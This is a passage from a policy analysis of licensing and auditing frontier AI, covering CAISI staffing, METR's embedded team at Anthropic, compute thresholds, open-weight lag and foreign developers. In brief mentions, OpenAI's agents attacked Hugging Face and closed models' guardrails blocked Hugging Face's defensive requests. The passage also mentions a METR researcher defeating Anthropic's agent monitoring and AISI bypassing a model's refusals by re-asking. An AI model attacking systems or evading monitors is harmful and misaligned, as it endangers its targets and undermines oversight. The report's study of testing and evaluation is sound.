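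Congress could also raise the pay limit. In 2016 it let the FDA pay scientists in hard-to-fill jobs up to the president's salary of $400,000. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would write CAISI into law and extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to Congress.wiki. In July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he did not yet know how much CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported.

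Hatheway also points out that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, but this is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of experts. The FDA does not own the hospitals where companies run drug trials, and a law could similarly require developers to provide computing power for official tests. IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI includes only about $6 million for computing, so CAISI would need developers' computing power for very large experiments.

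CAISI also depends on political support. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If the reports were right, outside experts could no longer check its work or learn from it.

### Which tests a government should run itself

Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of inspection and auditing, eight of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. They found that public bodies were more involved under four conditions:

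- The auditor has to see sensitive information.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- A failure could badly hurt people outside the company.

If these conditions are weak, efficiency matters more, and private auditors can usually handle a large number of products faster. Radio devices are the clearest example. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to take a direct part in the most dangerous AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would have private firms, under public supervision, run simpler tests that use only a model's answers and do most audits of a company's management and security.

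This is a sensible division for AI. A private auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but a test of whether a model helps people make a virus could reveal dangerous information, and a mistake could hurt many people who never used the model. The study describes what governments do, however, without measuring whether it works. A government can have formal authority and still know little about what it is approving. The study counts aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, yet the FAA left most of the 737 MAX plans to Boeing.

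Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff for AI. They scaled other agencies' staff to the size of the AI industry in 2024, and the results vary widely. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from nuclear cybersecurity, which has only 40 staff now, 1,250 to 2,000.

Stein and colleagues think that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Anthropic's framework lists four risks, so testing one developer's model might take up to 48 people, and testing models from five developers at the same time might take up to 240. If the releases were spread out, the same team could move from one developer to the next, but CAISI's present budget could not support even one full team of 48.

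### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators have usually had limited access to models, little information and little time. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outsiders roughly the access its employees have. He wrote that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

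Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can have certain details removed, such as customer data and some facts about how it builds its models, but METR may say what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the decision. Other evaluators get less. The biosafety group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

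METR had criticised Anthropic publicly before it had this access. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It depended on what Anthropic chose to show it or thought to mention when asked. Employees inside the company can come across things they did not know to ask about, as the FAA's engineers needed to do in the case of MCAS.

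Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The NRC's resident inspectors are an equally close match.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal duty of the operator | A voluntary grant by Anthropic |
| Who pays them | The government, mostly from compulsory fees | METR, which also receives computing credits from developers |
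| Who chooses them | The NRC | METR, which Anthropic chose |
| What they can publish | The NRC publishes most inspection reports | METR's findings, except for certain details |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None |

METR depends less on Anthropic than an auditor funded by fees depends on its clients. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times CAISI's yearly budget. But it needs developers to give it access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could end the arrangement, whereas a nuclear plant operator that tried to remove an NRC inspector would be breaking the law.

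Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Two inspectors can cover a nuclear plant because it changes slowly, its licence sets out what they should check, and specialists can come and help. METR's team has fewer of these advantages, so it will probably do better at investigating a few important questions than at certifying that everything is in order. In March one METR researcher found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents after trying to defeat it for three weeks.

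Evaluators with this much access also become targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Congress could copy the NRC's rule on access to make the access that Anthropic granted voluntarily a legal duty, and send government inspectors instead of METR. Placing six inspectors at each of the five developers with CAISI agreements would take 30 people, nearly as many as CAISI can now afford to employ.

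## Industry structure and enforcement

Inspectors can work only at companies the regulator knows about, so a regulator also needs a way to find and stop developers that never applied for permission. The FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC can usually do both, because offenders either need help from other people or leave visible evidence.

### How the four agencies catch violators

A company that sold an unapproved drug would need doctors to prescribe it, pharmacies to stock it and insurers to pay for it. Doctors and pharmacists could lose their licences, and an insurer normally pays only for drugs on its list of covered products, called a formulary. Carpenter and Ezell call the insurance market a de facto regulator for this reason.

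An aircraft must carry a registration number, and people at airports notice when it takes off and lands. Insurers and lenders usually require a valid airworthiness certificate, so an airline that ignored the FAA would soon have trouble financing its fleet. A nuclear reactor is even harder to hide because it takes years to build on a large site and runs on enriched uranium, which only a few licensed suppliers sell. A pirate radio station can start up in an attic, but the FCC can locate it by tracing its signal.

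Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may also depend on an oligopoly, an industry with few firms, though they say nobody has proved this. The drug industry has many companies, but far fewer of them work on any one disease.

The number of firms matters more to a regulator when violations are hard to detect. The FCC's small staff can oversee millions of spectrum licences because interference is easy to detect. There are thousands of banks, and they can hide their mistakes for years. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at government agencies. AI developers can also hide what they are doing, so a regulator with a few hundred staff could oversee them only if their number stayed small.

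### How many developers there are

The industry is very small by the published thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The California and New York laws apply to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue, so by this count they would cover two companies.

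That count is almost certainly too low, because it relies on outside estimates and developers seldom disclose how much computation they use. A table by Epoch AI has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it marks its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25, as speculative. A regulator would need the power to demand the true figures from developers. Even so, the true count would probably be a handful of companies, well within what one agency could supervise.

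The industry also has few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers train on, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Carpenter and Ezell think cloud providers could notice a large training run even if the developer didn't disclose it. The providers would then have the role that pharmacies and insurers have for drugs.

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to know who their customers were, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. According to CSIS, the later laws in California and New York put duties only on developers. These laws therefore leave out the companies that rent out computing power, which are best placed to report a developer that stays silent.

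### Cheaper training

A cloud provider is more likely to notice a large training run than a small one. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, training a model like Grok 4 would occupy about 145,000 chips for 100 days, which a provider would easily recognise as unusual. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 would have needed only about 1,200 chips over the same period.

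Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on it.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

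Grok 4 and the two Chinese models have scores too close to rank, but the Chinese models used roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's computation. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. This threshold covers GPT-4 but excludes the two Chinese models, which score at least 20 points higher. The EU's AI Office can extend those duties to individual models below the threshold, but the American laws give regulators no such power.

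The gap in real effort is smaller than the table suggests. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on an earlier model, R1, but CSIS points out that hundreds of experiments came before the final run. A developer therefore needs more hardware than its final run implies, which makes it somewhat easier to find. A compute threshold is still better for finding the leading developers than for measuring danger, and it goes out of date within months.

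### Models that nobody can recall

In June the Commerce Department was able to take Fable 5 offline worldwide because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. It could not have done that to Kimi K2.5, because the model's developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights. Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, which may already be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, Britain's AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

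Much depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks.

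More recent estimates differ on how the lag is changing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

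The estimates differ partly because the indexes measure different things. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, although Raschka puts it only 95 days behind in general ability. All these estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have had the same abilities in-house for months.

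### What a six-month review would delay

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model today, and the law requires a six-month review before release. A foreign developer not subject to that law is four months behind and will publish the weights of an equally capable model. The public would then get the open model two months before the closed one, whereas without the review it would get the closed model four months before the open one.

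The review would therefore delay the public's first access to these abilities by four months rather than six. It would not delay the open version, which lacks reliable safeguards.

This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the follower can catch up without using the American model. Many people believe that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several leading Chinese companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Chinese developers could not begin catching up until the American model went on sale, the open version would arrive in month 10 and the review would delay everything by the full six months.

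The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let L be the lag in months, R the length of the review and f the share of the review's delay that also holds up the follower. The open model then arrives in month

L + fR

and it comes out before the reviewed model whenever L + fR is less than R. With a lag of four months and a review of six, that happens if f is below one third. The table shows the two extremes for a six-month review.

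| Lag | Follower works independently (f = 0) | Follower needs the released model (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Open model arrives in month 2, four months before the reviewed one | Open model arrives in month 8 |
| 4 months | Open model arrives in month 4, two months before the reviewed one | Open model arrives in month 10 |
| 7 months | Reviewed model arrives in month 6, one month before the open one | Open model arrives in month 13 |

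A long review could also hurt defenders. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix their software before attackers get something similar. If a review kept the closed model from everyone for six months, defenders and attackers might both first get a model this capable in month 4, when the open one came out. The June executive order avoids this by letting selected companies use a model early. Even without early access, a 30-day review would do less damage, because the closed model would still go on sale three months before the open one.

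American open-weight developers would suffer most if the law covered them too. A model like Ergo, already about six months behind, would come out a year after the closed model it matches. The regulator could reasonably clear it faster because it would already have examined that level of ability, but it would still have to check what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards.

### Do licences protect the largest firms?

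Critics say a licence would protect the companies that can afford one, and supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small firms. The published thresholds mostly do exempt them. The AI Kill Switch Act in the table is a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

| Law or proposal | Minimum training | Minimum size of company |
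|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research |
| FRONTIER Act, outside verification | 10^26 operations | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in computing | $500 million in the previous year from the system itself |
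| ControlAI's training licence | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| National AI Charter Act | None | None |

A start-up with little revenue would be exempt from four of the seven. Most start-ups would in practice be exempt from ControlAI's licence and the EU's duties, but a well-funded one would not. If each H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at the same 40 per cent of top speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $170 million.

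The clear exception is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. Every AI company would have to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth less than $1 billion would apply to a new authority, and larger ones would need approval from Congress. The framework doesn't define an AI company. The critics are right that this plan would burden small firms, but hardly right that it would favour large ones, because it would also stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

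Exempting start-ups doesn't help a company that has just outgrown the exemption. If compliance costs $20 million a year regardless of size, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The smaller company might put off crossing the exemption threshold, or sell itself to a rival already above it. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties or having the government pay for the first review.

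The exemptions also cover fast followers, which is a harder problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 fall below every compute threshold in the table. Michigan legislators have tried to close this gap with a bill that covers models that use at least $5 million of computing, if the developer has spent $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to include DeepSeek-R1. New York's legislators removed a similar provision before their law was final. Lowering the threshold brings in more fast followers, but also more start-ups. The regulator then has more companies to watch, which weakens the oligopoly that Carpenter and Ezell think approval may need.

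### Foreign developers and the China argument

David Sacks objects that American models would have to wait for testing while Chinese ones would not. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers can't make the same complaint about sales in the United States. A Swiss company needs FDA approval to sell a drug there, and Airbus needs FAA approval for a design before American airlines can fly it. A foreign rival that avoided American rules would gain nothing in the American market, because customs officers, pharmacies and airlines would keep its product out.

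A downloaded model passes none of these people. The government could still create some checkpoints by forbidding American cloud companies to host unapproved models and American businesses to use them. In late July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at such a ban on Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Within days 235 companies, which had a lot at stake, signed a letter against restricting open models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese models' share of business use had risen from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent by July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but the rise shows how quickly users will switch models.

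A ban would also take a useful tool from defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but the models' guardrails blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

A ban on American use would not stop attackers abroad. A hacker in another country can download a model there and attack an American hospital without going through the American market. Control over market access gives a regulator power over companies that want American customers, so it works well against unfair competition but does little to prevent misuse.

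The main proposals do little to regulate open models or foreign developers. Demis Hassabis wants his standards body to review every frontier model, open or closed, from any country, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how it would compel Chinese developers to take part. The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open models. The FRONTIER Act relies on fines and prison sentences, which would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could shut down a model on its developer's servers but not the copies on other people's computers.

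CAISI can test a foreign open-weight model without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. It found that the model's cyber abilities were significantly below those of the strongest closed American models. By then anyone could download the model, so CAISI could use the test to warn defenders but not to prevent the release.

Chip controls are the only measure here that can slow a foreign developer before it has a model to publish, but some restricted chips get past them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases as a result, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the Chinese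 lag could grow to nine months if limits on distillation also work. By the calculation above, that would leave time for a six-month review. But DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, which American licensing cannot control.

An agreement between governments would cover more than chip controls do. Carpenter and Ezell think common rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders. China's developers would have to accept limits on publishing weights, but Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access to AI provides more security than technological barriers do.
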